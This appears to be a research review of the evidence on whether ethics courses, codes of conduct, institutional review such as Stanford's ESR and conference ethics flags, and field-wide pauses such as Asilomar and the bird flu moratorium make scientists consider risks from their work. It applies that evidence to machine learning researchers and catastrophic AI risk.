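| Judgement about ethical problems | 0.41 | 23 |
| Behaviour, actual or planned | 0.69 | 5 |

The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's scores are. An effect of 0.64 means that the average person who took a course knew more than about 74% of people who had not. That is a respectable result, given that many courses last less than a day.

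The figure for behaviour is the highest in the table but the least reliable. It comes from five results covering 121 people, and it includes what people planned to do and how confident they were that they could do it. Someone who leaves a course feeling ready to confront a dishonest colleague would count as a success even if she never did.

Two older reviews pooled a wider range of science ethics courses. In 2009, Alison Antes and colleagues combined evaluations of 26 programmes and called the overall benefit modest. In 2017, Logan Watts and colleagues combined 66 studies. According to Katsarov and colleagues, the 2017 review found an average effect of 0.78 on knowledge but only 0.25 on moral judgement and 0.39 on moral reasoning. So both recent reviews found that courses improve knowledge more than reasoning.

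Even these figures may be too high. Katsarov and colleagues found signs that studies without a comparison group overestimate effects, especially on knowledge. In the 2009 review, courses also tended to look more effective when their own instructors evaluated them. Those instructors may have been better teachers, but they also had a reason to want good results. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) pooled 25 programmes for business students and professionals and found a minimal effect.

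### Two and a half hours with the whole laboratory

Most ethics courses teach researchers separately from the colleagues they will have to make decisions with. In *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, published in January 2020, Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues instead tested training in which trainers visited a laboratory and had everyone discuss a project they were working on. The trial covered 184 people in 34 science and engineering laboratories at two Californian institutions, and the team chose at random which laboratories got the training.

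The training consisted of a 90-minute session on managing data and, two weeks later, an hour on deciding who counts as an author of a paper. The trainers did not tell anyone what was ethical. A graduate student from each laboratory helped choose the project and lead the conversation, so that the head of the laboratory would not dominate it. The trainers also demonstrated a website where teams can store data and record who did what.

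People in trained laboratories answered the last survey four and a half months after the training, and those in untrained laboratories answered it at the equivalent time. Relative to untrained laboratories, the odds that people in trained ones reported that discussion at work had changed their views on research ethics roughly doubled, and the odds that they reported having an authorship policy rose about eightfold. Plemmons and colleagues point out that the rise in reported authorship policies need not mean laboratories adopted new ones, because the training may have taught people that an arrangement they already had counted as a policy. The number who reported a data management policy did not detectably change.

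Members of trained laboratories also saw ethics as more relevant to their work, described discussions as more respectful and reported fewer disagreements. They said they better understood the reasons for policies on authorship and data, and they placed more importance on keeping old versions of data and manuscripts.

This is the best evidence that training can affect discussion, and it is much stronger than a before-and-after quiz. But the results are people's own descriptions of their laboratories. After two sessions on how to talk to each other, participants knew what a good answer looked like, though they may have forgotten by the last survey. About 65% of people in the trained laboratories answered that survey, compared with 76% in the others, so some who found the training useless may have dropped out.

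Fewer disagreements are also an ambiguous result. A rule that settles a quarrel between two students over who is first author on a paper is good. But with catastrophic AI risk, the problem in many groups seems to be that nobody mentions it, so a successful discussion might well produce more disagreement.

The volunteers were also unusual. At the main university, the team invited 458 laboratories, and 30 (7%) completed the study, each receiving $1,000 towards students' travel. Plemmons and colleagues reasonably reply that volunteers are the people who would sign up for such training, but a university that wants to reach everyone else can't rely much on the results.

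### Did anyone do anything differently?

A second study came closer to measuring decisions. In *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026) held one discussion about data management, lasting about 90 minutes, in each of 19 laboratories at the University of Illinois. They had invited 968 laboratory heads, so about 2% took part. The discussion leader was not an expert on data management and gave no advice about it.

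About four months later, the 107 participants' answers had improved by nearly the same amounts as in California. The effects ranged from about 1.0 to 1.6 standard deviations, far more than most ethics courses achieve. This is limited confirmation of the Californian result, because the Illinois study did not assign laboratories at random and used the untrained laboratories from the Californian trial as its comparison group. If those laboratories were unusual, the error would affect both studies.

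Plemmons and colleagues also asked the laboratories for their written data management plans before and after the discussion. Twelve laboratories supplied documents both times. Nine had changed nothing, two had made small additions, and one had replaced a fairly standard plan with an informal note on the views of the laboratory's head.

People interviewed more than a year after the discussions reported changes in practice that a written plan would not show. Laboratory heads described better arrangements for signing up for shared equipment, and spreadsheets that people fill in at every experiment. A graduate student said that the old plan had been fine but "we didn't really all agree that we needed to follow it". However, only nine of the 54 people invited agreed to be interviewed, and they may have been the most enthusiastic.

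Another account of discussions in research teams, *Research integrity in practice*, includes one clear case of a changed decision. A participant's team cut the number of interviews in a project, partly to avoid collecting data it would not use. Most comments were vaguer. One, for example, was that the discussions had made someone a more ethically conscious researcher.

A few experiments have measured how people outside research behave after ethics teaching. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) found two studies of honesty in the laboratory and two of students' donations to charity. Together, the four studies suggested no overall effect, but Schwitzgebel thought there was too little evidence to conclude anything.

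He then ran a bigger test with the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, published in 2020. They assigned 1,143 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes in a group discussion. The team obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group.

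So less than a day of teaching can change real behaviour, as measured by what students bought rather than what they reported. But a researcher who decides that AI might be catastrophic usually doesn't know what to do about it, whereas students who object to factory farming can stop buying meat.

### Biology classes, a student competition and computing courses

Few biologists have had training on misuse, though plenty of teaching material exists. Smith and colleagues point to textbooks and handbooks for team exercises from the University of Bradford, as well as online courses. But controlled trials that follow biologists' lab work after such teaching are hard to find, and neither the California study nor the Illinois study covered misuse.

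iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living things, runs the best-known practical programme. Teams have to tell the organisers which organisms and genetic parts they will use, and get permission for riskier work. Judges also reward teams for considering how their projects could affect society. Students who have to describe the hazards of their own project in writing must consider them at least once, which many of the postdoctoral researchers surveyed by Greene and colleagues had never done for their own work.

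No one knows whether the habit lasts. Every team has to follow the same rules, so the competition has no untrained group for comparison. Comparing former competitors with other biology students a few years later would be hard to interpret, because people who give up a summer to engineer bacteria probably already differed from their classmates. A fairer test would randomly assign some teams to discuss misuse with a mentor several times during the project, while the others only filled in the forms.

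Several universities have added short ethics modules to ordinary technical courses in computing. Harvard began in 2017, with philosophers helping to write modules for classes on subjects such as machine learning. In 2023 Northeastern University reported that its modules had improved students' moral attitudes and that students felt better prepared for ethical questions at work. These results measure stated attitudes and confidence, so they don't show what the students went on to build.

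### Why some courses work better than others

The most useful finding by Katsarov and colleagues concerns how a course presents a problem. Some courses taught theory without concrete problems, and others had students deliberate about cases in a detached way. Practical courses had students imagine how they would deal with a situation themselves, including the pressures and emotions involved.

| Type of course | Effect on knowledge | Effect on judgement |
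|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 0.53 | Too few studies |
| Deliberative | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Practical | 1.01 | 0.63 |

In an AI ethics class, a deliberative exercise could be a debate about whether companies should publish their most capable models. A practical exercise would put a student in charge of a model that has just given a worrying answer in a biology test. The model is due for release on Friday, her manager thinks the test is unreliable, and she has to decide whom to call and what to say. Detached discussion of cases is widely seen as the best way to teach ethics, but it did almost nothing to improve students' judgement.

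This comparison was not an experiment, so the practical courses may also have had better teachers. Katsarov and colleagues could not check this, because few studies described who taught the course. But the advantage remained after they accounted for several other features of the courses.

Other common advice about training has less support. Courses that covered more cases were no more effective, perhaps because teachers rushed through them. Many teachers nonetheless believe in repetition. Courses shorter than five hours did somewhat worse overall, but beyond that, results did not keep improving with length. People on compulsory courses gained less knowledge than volunteers, which is a problem for anyone trying to reach people who are not interested.

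*Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program* (2026) tested a follow-up to ethics training with 195 doctoral students in biology and biomedicine. All of them took a revised course, and a randomly chosen group also did a monthly exercise for the next five months. In the exercise, students described a recent professional challenge and what they had done about it, and said how they intended to use the strategies from the course. The exercise did not increase how often students reported using those strategies.

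Most of the 11 students interviewed still thought the exercise had made them more reflective. It may have helped in ways the survey missed, but more likely people are poor judges of how much training has changed them, which is a reason to be careful with the California and Illinois results too. The study also found lasting gains among students who had scored low before the course. Some of this improvement is probably luck, because people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next.

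Training may work better when a respected senior scientist leads it. The workplace studies that Greene and colleagues cite found that people's attention to safety depends partly on local norms, and a laboratory head does a lot to set those. But none of these studies tested who should lead. In California the team gave a graduate student part of the job of leading, because juniors may not speak freely when the person who decides on their careers runs the discussion. In Illinois the laboratory head took part without leading. One research scientist there said it had helped to hear that even senior people have blind spots, so senior colleagues may do more good by admitting they are unsure than by lecturing.

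### What the codes ask for

Codes of conduct are cheaper than courses and reach more people. The main international document for chemists is the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which chemists from 24 countries drew up in 2015 with support from the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body. The guidelines' core principle is that people should use chemistry to benefit humanity and protect the environment. They also call for teaching about misuse and for chemists to make sure nobody uses their materials or equipment for weapons.

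Biologists have the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, developed in 2021 by Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a global network of science academies. The guidelines' ten principles include obeying the law, assessing risks throughout a project and weighing potential harms when publishing results.

Both documents mainly guide institutions that want to write their own codes, so they will affect a working scientist only if her university or professional society adopts something similar and tells her about it. Both also leave her to make the hard judgement about whether her work is dangerous. Marris and colleagues argue that policies on dual-use research tend to treat danger as a property of the work itself, when it depends on who uses the work and in what setting. A biologist who follows a code may consider whether a result is dangerous, but she would need knowledge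 of weapons programmes that the code can't give her.

Some rules are much more concrete. Smith and colleagues describe guidance that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued in 2007 for the centres that store and supply microbes. A centre should be certified for the level of hazard it handles, should not make its organisms more hazardous, and should be able to trace everything it sends out. An inspector can ask such a centre where a particular sample went, but can't check whether a scientist has been mindful.

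More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, under which catastrophic and existential risks require proportionate planning and mitigation. Six years later, most respondents to AI Impacts' survey did not claim to have views of their own on smarter-than-human machines. Most of them were not signatories, so this doesn't show that signing had no effect on the people who signed. But the principles evidently did not make it necessary for an ordinary researcher to think about the subject.

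### Does a code change decisions?

The best-known experiment on this question studied people in software engineering, a field close to machine learning. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society in computing, affects decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. They told only some participants to consider the code, and found no detectable difference between the two groups' answers.

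These answers fall between an attitude and a decision on the scale of outcomes, because the problems were hypothetical. The result is still discouraging, because it should be easier to change what people say they would do than what they do under pressure from a manager. The experiment also showed people the code as they made their choices, whereas a working developer might last have seen it years ago, if ever.

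The experiment had only 168 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. It also tested only one way a code could matter, by informing a person's own judgement. A code could also support an engineer who refuses to work on a product she already thinks is unsafe, or it could matter if people lost their jobs for breaking it. Doctors can lose their licence for serious misconduct, but nobody needs a licence to train a neural network, and a programmer expelled from the computing society can keep programming.

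The idea that moral reminders make people behave better has much less support than it used to. In a famous 2008 study, students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat on a test, while others did. A 2018 replication across many laboratories found no such effect.

Greene and colleagues note that official guidance and codes had for years urged life scientists to practise a "culture of responsibility". Most of the life scientists surveyed in 2022 still fell short of their own standards. They might have done even worse without the codes, but a single survey can't show whether that is so.

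### Learning to recite

A critic could argue that ethics training mostly teaches people to say the right things, and the results for codes support this. Katsarov and colleagues found that courses in which students applied ethical guidelines improved knowledge but brought no additional improvement in judgement. Across all outcomes, courses that left guidelines out did better than those that covered them superficially. The reviewers suggest that people may resist conclusions they have not reached themselves, or may stop thinking once they are given the answer.

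Training may even encourage people to make excuses for themselves. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports an experiment on about 200 active researchers, some of whom did a short writing exercise meant to help them keep to their ethical standards. Afterwards they were no less willing than the others to use dubious practices such as selective reporting, and there were signs that the exercise had encouraged some of them to rationalise such practices.

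Defenders of ethics training can reply that people can't consider a risk they have never heard of. A biologist who doesn't know the term "dual-use" won't ask whether her project is an example, and even a dull lecture could prompt her to ask. Training doesn't have to supply the answers. The Californian trainers supplied none, and people in the laboratories they visited still came to think that ethics mattered more to their work.

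The objection is more serious for catastrophic AI risk than for authorship. Everyone agrees that it is wrong to leave a student's name off her own paper, so a teacher who gets the class to repeat this does little harm. But experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control. A course that trained researchers to put the risk at 10% would give them an answer without the reasons for it, and their views would be no firmer than before. It would be better to have them argue both sides and defend their conclusions.

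### What would work on machine learning researchers?

Machine learning researchers would almost certainly gain knowledge from ethics training too. They are at least as good at learning definitions as anyone else, and many of them don't know the basic terms of AI safety. A course of a few hours could teach them those terms, and would probably do more than the five minutes of reading in Field's experiment, which had no clear effect on AI researchers' opinions.

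Discussion within a research group is also promising. The Californian trial included engineering laboratories, and a university machine learning group is much like the groups in the trial, with a professor, several students and a shared interest in publishing. A company team may be different, because even a very good discussion among engineers could change nothing if a director three levels above them decides what to release.

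The subject matter is a bigger obstacle. Authorship and data affect everyone in a laboratory every week, and a group can settle its own disputes about them. Catastrophic AI risk seems remote from a project on, say, image compression, and no group can resolve it alone. A discussion would have to identify how the group's work relates to the risk. This is easy for some groups, such as those that train agents to use computers. Others might honestly conclude after a short discussion that their project makes no difference, and that shouldn't count as a failure.

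Recruitment would be hard too. If only 7% of laboratories volunteer to discuss authorship for $1,000, groups that never think about catastrophe are unlikely to volunteer to discuss it. Compulsory sessions would reach them but might teach them less. A supervisor could avoid choosing between voluntary and compulsory sessions by raising the subject at an ordinary group meeting, where the group would discuss a current project and end by making a decision about it, such as which abilities to test before publishing the code.

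The case for a new code is weak. The evidence that applies most directly to machine learning is the experiment on software developers, which found no effect. A code for AI researchers would be more likely to work if it named specific actions that somebody could check, as the rules for microbe collections do. Some machine learning conferences partly do this by requiring authors to write about the ethics of their papers, which makes them think about their own work at least briefly.

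## Does institutional review make researchers consider risk?

In an institutional review, an organisation makes researchers answer questions about risk before they can get a grant or publish. Conference organisers use a light form of this when they require an ethics statement. American biologists who work with dangerous pathogens have faced more demanding reviews since 2012, and in the early years reviewers flagged very few projects. In AI, a review tied to grant money seems to have changed some projects, while reviews before publication have mostly changed how authors write about their work.

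### Why review might work, and why it might not

Training and codes leave researchers to raise the subject of risk themselves, whereas review raises it at a set time. Suppose a doctoral student plans to build an AI agent that finds security holes in software. She may intend to think about who else could use it but never do so. A funder who asks about this on the application form makes her consider the question while she can still change the plan. If the funder withholds the money until she answers, she has a reason not to ignore the question. If someone outside the project reads her answer, she also has to convince a person who doesn't share her group's assumptions.

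Review can fail to make a researcher consider risk. She might copy a colleague's answer from last year, or the form might list particular dangers and leave out those her work poses. She might also decide that once a committee has approved the project, its risks are the committee's responsibility. Review would then make her less engaged with risk than before, by giving official support to the idea that catastrophe is somebody else's job.

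### American rules for dual-use biology

The dispute over the bird flu experiments led to the first American rules in March 2012, and the government has rewritten them several times since.

| Year | What triggers a review | Who has to look |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Certain experiments on listed pathogens and toxins | Government funding agencies |
| 2014 | The same | Scientists and their universities as well |
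| 2017 | Work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic | The funding department |
| 2024 | Many more agents and types of experiment | Scientists, universities and funders |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, depending on what the experiment could lead to | All of these and an independent body |

Under the early rules, a project needed special attention only if it used one of 15 listed agents and involved one of seven listed kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. According to Medical Xpress (2014), the 2014 rules required scientists to tell their university if a project raised concerns, and the university had to assess it and report to the government or risk losing federal money.

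The 2024 policy widened the lists, though less than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy placed substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators. It took effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order that same week called for its replacement.

The order concerned "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that make a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or evade the immune system. In response, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ended funding for such work in certain foreign countries and suspended it elsewhere. It also had all grant holders review their own projects, according to a summary from the University of Maine. Agencies suspended 40 projects in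 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced all earlier rules with a policy that bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists who apply for federal life science funding must state in writing whether their project is, or could become, such research. They must keep checking as the work goes on, and stop if the answer changes.

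If a scientist answers that her project might qualify, she and a university panel of at least five experts must weigh the risks against the benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. An independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. If she answers no, she can usually carry on, but the independent body may audit up to a quarter of such answers each year. She can lose federal funding for up to five years if she deliberately gives a false answer. But an unsure scientist still has a reason to dismiss her doubts, because answering "maybe" leads to much more work than answering "no".

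The new system was not fully running in late 2026. One clause of the policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue detailed guidance, and another gave them 180 days. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised guidance within 120 days and kept the suspended projects on hold until then. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed those projects as paused in *Immediate*, its running list of rule changes, and advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

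Scientists disagree about what the policy will do. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks it could prove anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told reporters that it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. A vague rule has an advantage over a list, because a scientist has to think about her own experiment to apply it. But if she can't tell what the rule covers, she may switch to a safer topic without learning much about the risk.

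### Three manuscripts in 16,000

In the years before and just after the 2012 rules, reviewers hardly ever found anything to worry about. Rappert's *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* collects the available figures.

| Reviewer | Items reviewed | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology manuscripts | 28 |
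| NIH, outside projects on dangerous pathogens, early 2012 | 381 projects | 10 |
| NIH, projects in its own laboratories, early 2012 | 404 projects | 0 |

Nature's publisher rejected none of its 28 manuscripts because of the danger. As far as Rappert could tell, no formal review of civilian research since 2003 had ended with a decision that the risks outweighed the benefits. The closest was the bird flu case, in which a federal advisory board recommended leaving details out of two papers and then changed its mind.

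One explanation is that dangerous research is rare. This is surely true of the journals, since most biology papers have nothing to do with making pathogens more dangerous. It explains the NIH figures less well, because all 785 projects used dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the ten flagged projects were distributed at random among the 785, the probability that all ten would be in the outside group is less than one in a thousand. Either NIH's own scientists did much less risky work, or the people who assessed the two groups used different standards.

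Reviewers may also have missed risks. Most of these schemes relied on scientists to notice the danger in their own work, but few biologists had learned to do this, and they had a conflict of interest. Reviewers also tended to assume that research would bring benefits but wanted proof of harm. And they looked at one experiment or paper at a time. When scientists reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005, they completed work that funders had supported for years, so a reviewer who saw only the final paper had little left to decide.

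Scientists' own behaviour suggests that formal review missed some of their concerns. In the 2007 survey of American life scientists, 15% of those who answered had changed their work over fears of misuse, a far higher share than reviewers flagged. Some of these worries may have been too minor for a committee to flag. In 2013, researchers who had found a new type of botulinum toxin decided to withhold its genetic sequence until an antitoxin existed. They raised the problem with government agencies themselves.

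Both explanations are probably partly right, but the counts can't show how much each contributes. To find out, specialists would have to recheck a random sample of the work reviewers passed. The audits in the 2026 policy could provide such a check for the first time, if the government publishes the results. Even then, a count of flagged projects would leave out scientists who thought hard about their projects and correctly decided they were safe.

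### Fifteen questions from the Netherlands

The Dutch government's Biosecurity Office took a gentler approach and built a free website where scientists can assess their own work. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes the site's 15 questions, which scientists answer with "yes", "no" or "unknown". Some resemble items on the American lists, such as whether the work could make an agent more transmissible or resistant to drugs. Others are broader, such as whether somebody could use the knowledge maliciously, or whether misuse could damage the economy or the environment. Each question comes with published examples, such as yeast that turns sugar into opiates.

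If a scientist answers "yes" or "unknown" to even one question, she should talk to her institution's biosafety adviser. Allowing "unknown" is a good idea because it lets her admit doubt without calling her own project dangerous. Vennis and colleagues also advise people to answer the questions again during a project, since results can change the answers. They note that authorities have often discussed the danger of a study only when it was about to be published.

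Before the launch, a committee of researchers, biosafety officers and other safety experts checked whether the questions were clear and complete. That check gives little evidence of how the questionnaire affects the people who fill it in. For security reasons the website stores no answers, so the Biosecurity Office can't use them to find out how often scientists answer "yes" or what they do next. The tool is also voluntary unless an institution requires it, so it will mostly reach people who were already wondering about risk.

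### Stanford makes the money wait

Ordinary university ethics boards rarely make AI researchers consider the wider risks of their work. American boards exist to protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Many boards won't review a project about an algorithm at all. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes Stanford University's attempt to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review.

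Researchers who apply for a grant from a large AI institute at Stanford include a short statement describing the main risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. For example, a team building an AI tutor to keep students from dropping out might realise that the tutor could learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep. The team could then bring in an expert on disadvantaged students and test the tutor separately on different groups.

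The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and sociology then reads the statements, raises risks the researchers have missed and suggests changes. The institute releases the money only after this review, though it keeps the final decision on every grant.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers about all of the large grants and 29% of the small ones. The problems it raised most often about the small grants were harm to minority groups, a failure to involve the people affected, dual use, and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and 100% were willing to go through it again.

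The 58% who reported an influence on their design is encouraging, but "influenced" could mean anything from a new experiment to a slightly different list of collaborators. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the projects might have changed anyway. The 100% is weaker evidence than it seems because anyone who wants another grant from the institute has to go through the review again. But about four in ten researchers reported no influence on their design, so not all of them were answering just to be polite.

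Nobody appears to have published a later evaluation. *Vulnerability in research ethics*, a 2024 paper, recommends the Stanford process as a model for funders but adds no new results. It is also unclear whether the process would get researchers to consider catastrophic AI risk. Dual use was a common topic, but loss of control was not among the problems the panel raised most often.

### What AI conferences ask for

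In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of these sections and sorted the consequences by area, such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. They found that some authors were specific and others vague, but the categories do not show how many authors considered a catastrophe.

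Authors had little reason to dwell on serious harm. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues make this point about grant applications in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). Funders tend to ask about benefits to the public, so applicants gain little by mentioning harm. Researchers submitting papers to a conference are in much the same position.

*Atomist or holist?* lists other problems with the statements: a lack of guidance, an unclear purpose and the time they took from other work. Such complaints probably help explain why the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers also published ethics guidelines that year, and that their reviewers accepted several papers on condition that the authors made changes and rejected one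 on ethical grounds.

By 2026 the three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, used combinations of statements, checklists and ethics flags (boxes that reviewers tick to request an ethics review). Authors can meet some of these requirements very quickly. The NeurIPS checklist has asked whether a paper discusses both good and bad effects on society, but authors are allowed to answer that the question doesn't apply. ICML's 2025 template included a ready-made sentence for authors who thought no consequences of their work needed highlighting.

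Flags are harder to ignore because they come from somebody else. ICLR reviewers flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew a great deal. ICLR publishes rejected papers along with their reviews, so Nishi and colleagues could see what authors did next. They found 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere, and compared each new version with the old one.

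| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The substantial changes included new safety tests, consent from participants and limits on who could get the data. But most authors did not change the research itself. In 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and some of these concessions were missing from the next version. In most of these cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical problem, so an author could reasonably hope that the next set of reviewers wouldn't notice it.

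The 17% may understate the effect of flags. Some authors may have dropped a project because of a flag, and the study would have missed them. It also left out about 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, where reviewers had the most influence. But the 17% could also be too high, because authors sometimes change their methods for unrelated reasons. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview took part, and one of them compared peer review to a coin flip.

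Most of these flags also had little to do with catastrophe. They covered issues such as fairness, privacy, research practice and harmful uses. An author could properly address every flag she received and still have no view on whether AI might escape human control.

### One project under two kinds of review

A team might train an AI model to redesign the outer shell of a harmless virus. Doctors use such viruses to carry gene therapies into the body, but some patients' immune systems destroy them before they deliver the treatment. The team hopes to find shells that avoid this. It does all the work on computers and plans to publish the model.

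Under the American rules of 2014, the team would have checked whether the virus was one of the 15 listed agents. It isn't, so the review would have ended there. The 2026 policy doesn't depend on a list of agents, but it prohibits purely computational work only if a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. If the team also planned to make the new shells in a laboratory, it would have to consider whether they counted as an agent that evades immunity.

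An open-ended review like Stanford's would start with the model's possible effects on society. A virologist on the panel might ask whether the same model would work on viruses that cause disease. The team could then test this before publishing, remove the relevant data or restrict access to the model. None of these steps would ruin the project, and the team might never have thought of them. But without a virologist, the panel could spend the whole meeting on whether the patient data included enough people from minority groups, which is a good question but wouldn't reveal the danger.

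Now suppose the team adds an experiment on a listed pathogen. A tired reviewer who knew nothing about AI would still catch this by checking the list, whereas a panel might miss it in a long proposal. Lists work well for dangers that experts have already identified. Experts haven't yet identified most of the dangers behind catastrophic AI risk, so a review that relied only on a list would probably pass almost everything, as the early biology reviews did.

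### Which features seem to matter

Timing probably matters a lot. Stanford's panel reviewed projects before they were funded, while conference reviewers see them after the experiments are finished, when a change of method could mean months of extra work. The Stanford and ICLR figures are not directly comparable, because 58% of researchers said the Stanford review had influenced them, whereas outsiders found changes in 17% of the ICLR papers. If Nishi and colleagues had coded the Stanford projects in the same way, the share might have been much lower than 58%.

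There is better evidence that a possible penalty affects researchers, at least in what they write. The same ICLR authors were more accommodating when a reviewer could still affect their score than when nobody could. This also suggests that a possible penalty alone produces promises, and that someone has to check later whether researchers kept them. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, which would be easy and would remove the incentive to resubmit in the hope that new reviewers won't raise the same concerns.

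The case for having researchers talk with outsiders rests on Stanford's survey and, less directly, on the Californian trial of laboratory discussions. Stanford combined early timing, a financial cost and outside advice, and no experiment has tested these separately, so it is unclear which of them produced the results. None of these studies measured whether researchers formed a considered view of catastrophic risk. The evidence justifies trying Stanford's approach elsewhere, but not assuming that it would work.

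A review tied to university grants would also miss many of the people who matter most, because researchers at the companies that train the largest models don't depend on those grants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie a similar review to something its researchers compete for, such as permission to hire an intern. Computing time would be the obvious choice for a team that trains large models.

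## When has a whole field taken up a risk from its own work?

Institutional review deals with one project at a time, so a researcher can pass it without discussing the risk with anyone else in her field. A few times, scientists have instead asked all their colleagues to hold off on certain work. Biologists did this over recombinant DNA in 1974, bird flu in 2012 and mirror life in 2024. AI researchers have also signed public warnings, most notably in 2023 and 2026, but in those they asked much less of their readers.

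### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. One of them, Paul Berg, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague objected in 1971, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973, scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy had Berg lead a committee.

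In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signers had no evidence that such work had hurt anyone, and they described the hazard as potential. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method used in these experiments, so the request applied to the signers' own work too.

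As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside a laboratory. In June 1976, NIH issued rules based on the meeting (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The agency relaxed them over the following years as most of the work came to look safe, but American universities still have the biosafety committees that grew out of them.

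The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that Asilomar, which has a reputation as a model of how scientists can govern themselves, was "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. Participants started drawing up guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability, so some of them may have feared lawsuits more than bacteria.

The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. This probably let the participants agree within a few days, but it excluded some of the most serious dangers. The Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to use the new genetics for weapons, and better laboratory precautions could not stop it. The participants also said little about the people the technology would affect. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and temporarily halted the riskier experiments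 at Harvard and MIT.

Asilomar's narrow agenda may help explain why the biologists surveyed by Greene and colleagues were much more likely to have training on accidents than on misuse. It can't be the whole explanation, because accidents are a more ordinary part of laboratory life. But Asilomar made containment part of a biologist's job, and no comparable meeting did the same for preventing misuse.

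### Bird flu

In January 2012, about 40 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on certain research into how bird flu spreads. They included the heads of the two groups whose papers had started the dispute. A federal advisory board had already objected to publishing the papers in full, so the researchers were responding to pressure as well as raising a concern of their own. They wanted time to explain the work's benefits and to let governments decide on rules.

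The signers ran many of the laboratories that could do such research, so they could largely guarantee compliance. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. The signers ended it in January 2013 for countries that had settled their rules, though they had not persuaded their critics. The US government stopped funding such work in October 2014 and did not resume until December 2017. The signers' pause gave officials time, but government oversight lasted longer.

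### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life uses one form of each almost exclusively. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, though scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND.

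In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects for the National Science Foundation to fund, and chose mirror bacteria. John Glass, who was there, told Ornes that everyone thought the idea was cool. He also said that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. Chemists had warned in 1992 that normal life would have no defence against mirror organisms, but synthetic biologists had not seriously considered the warning because nobody was close to making such an organism.

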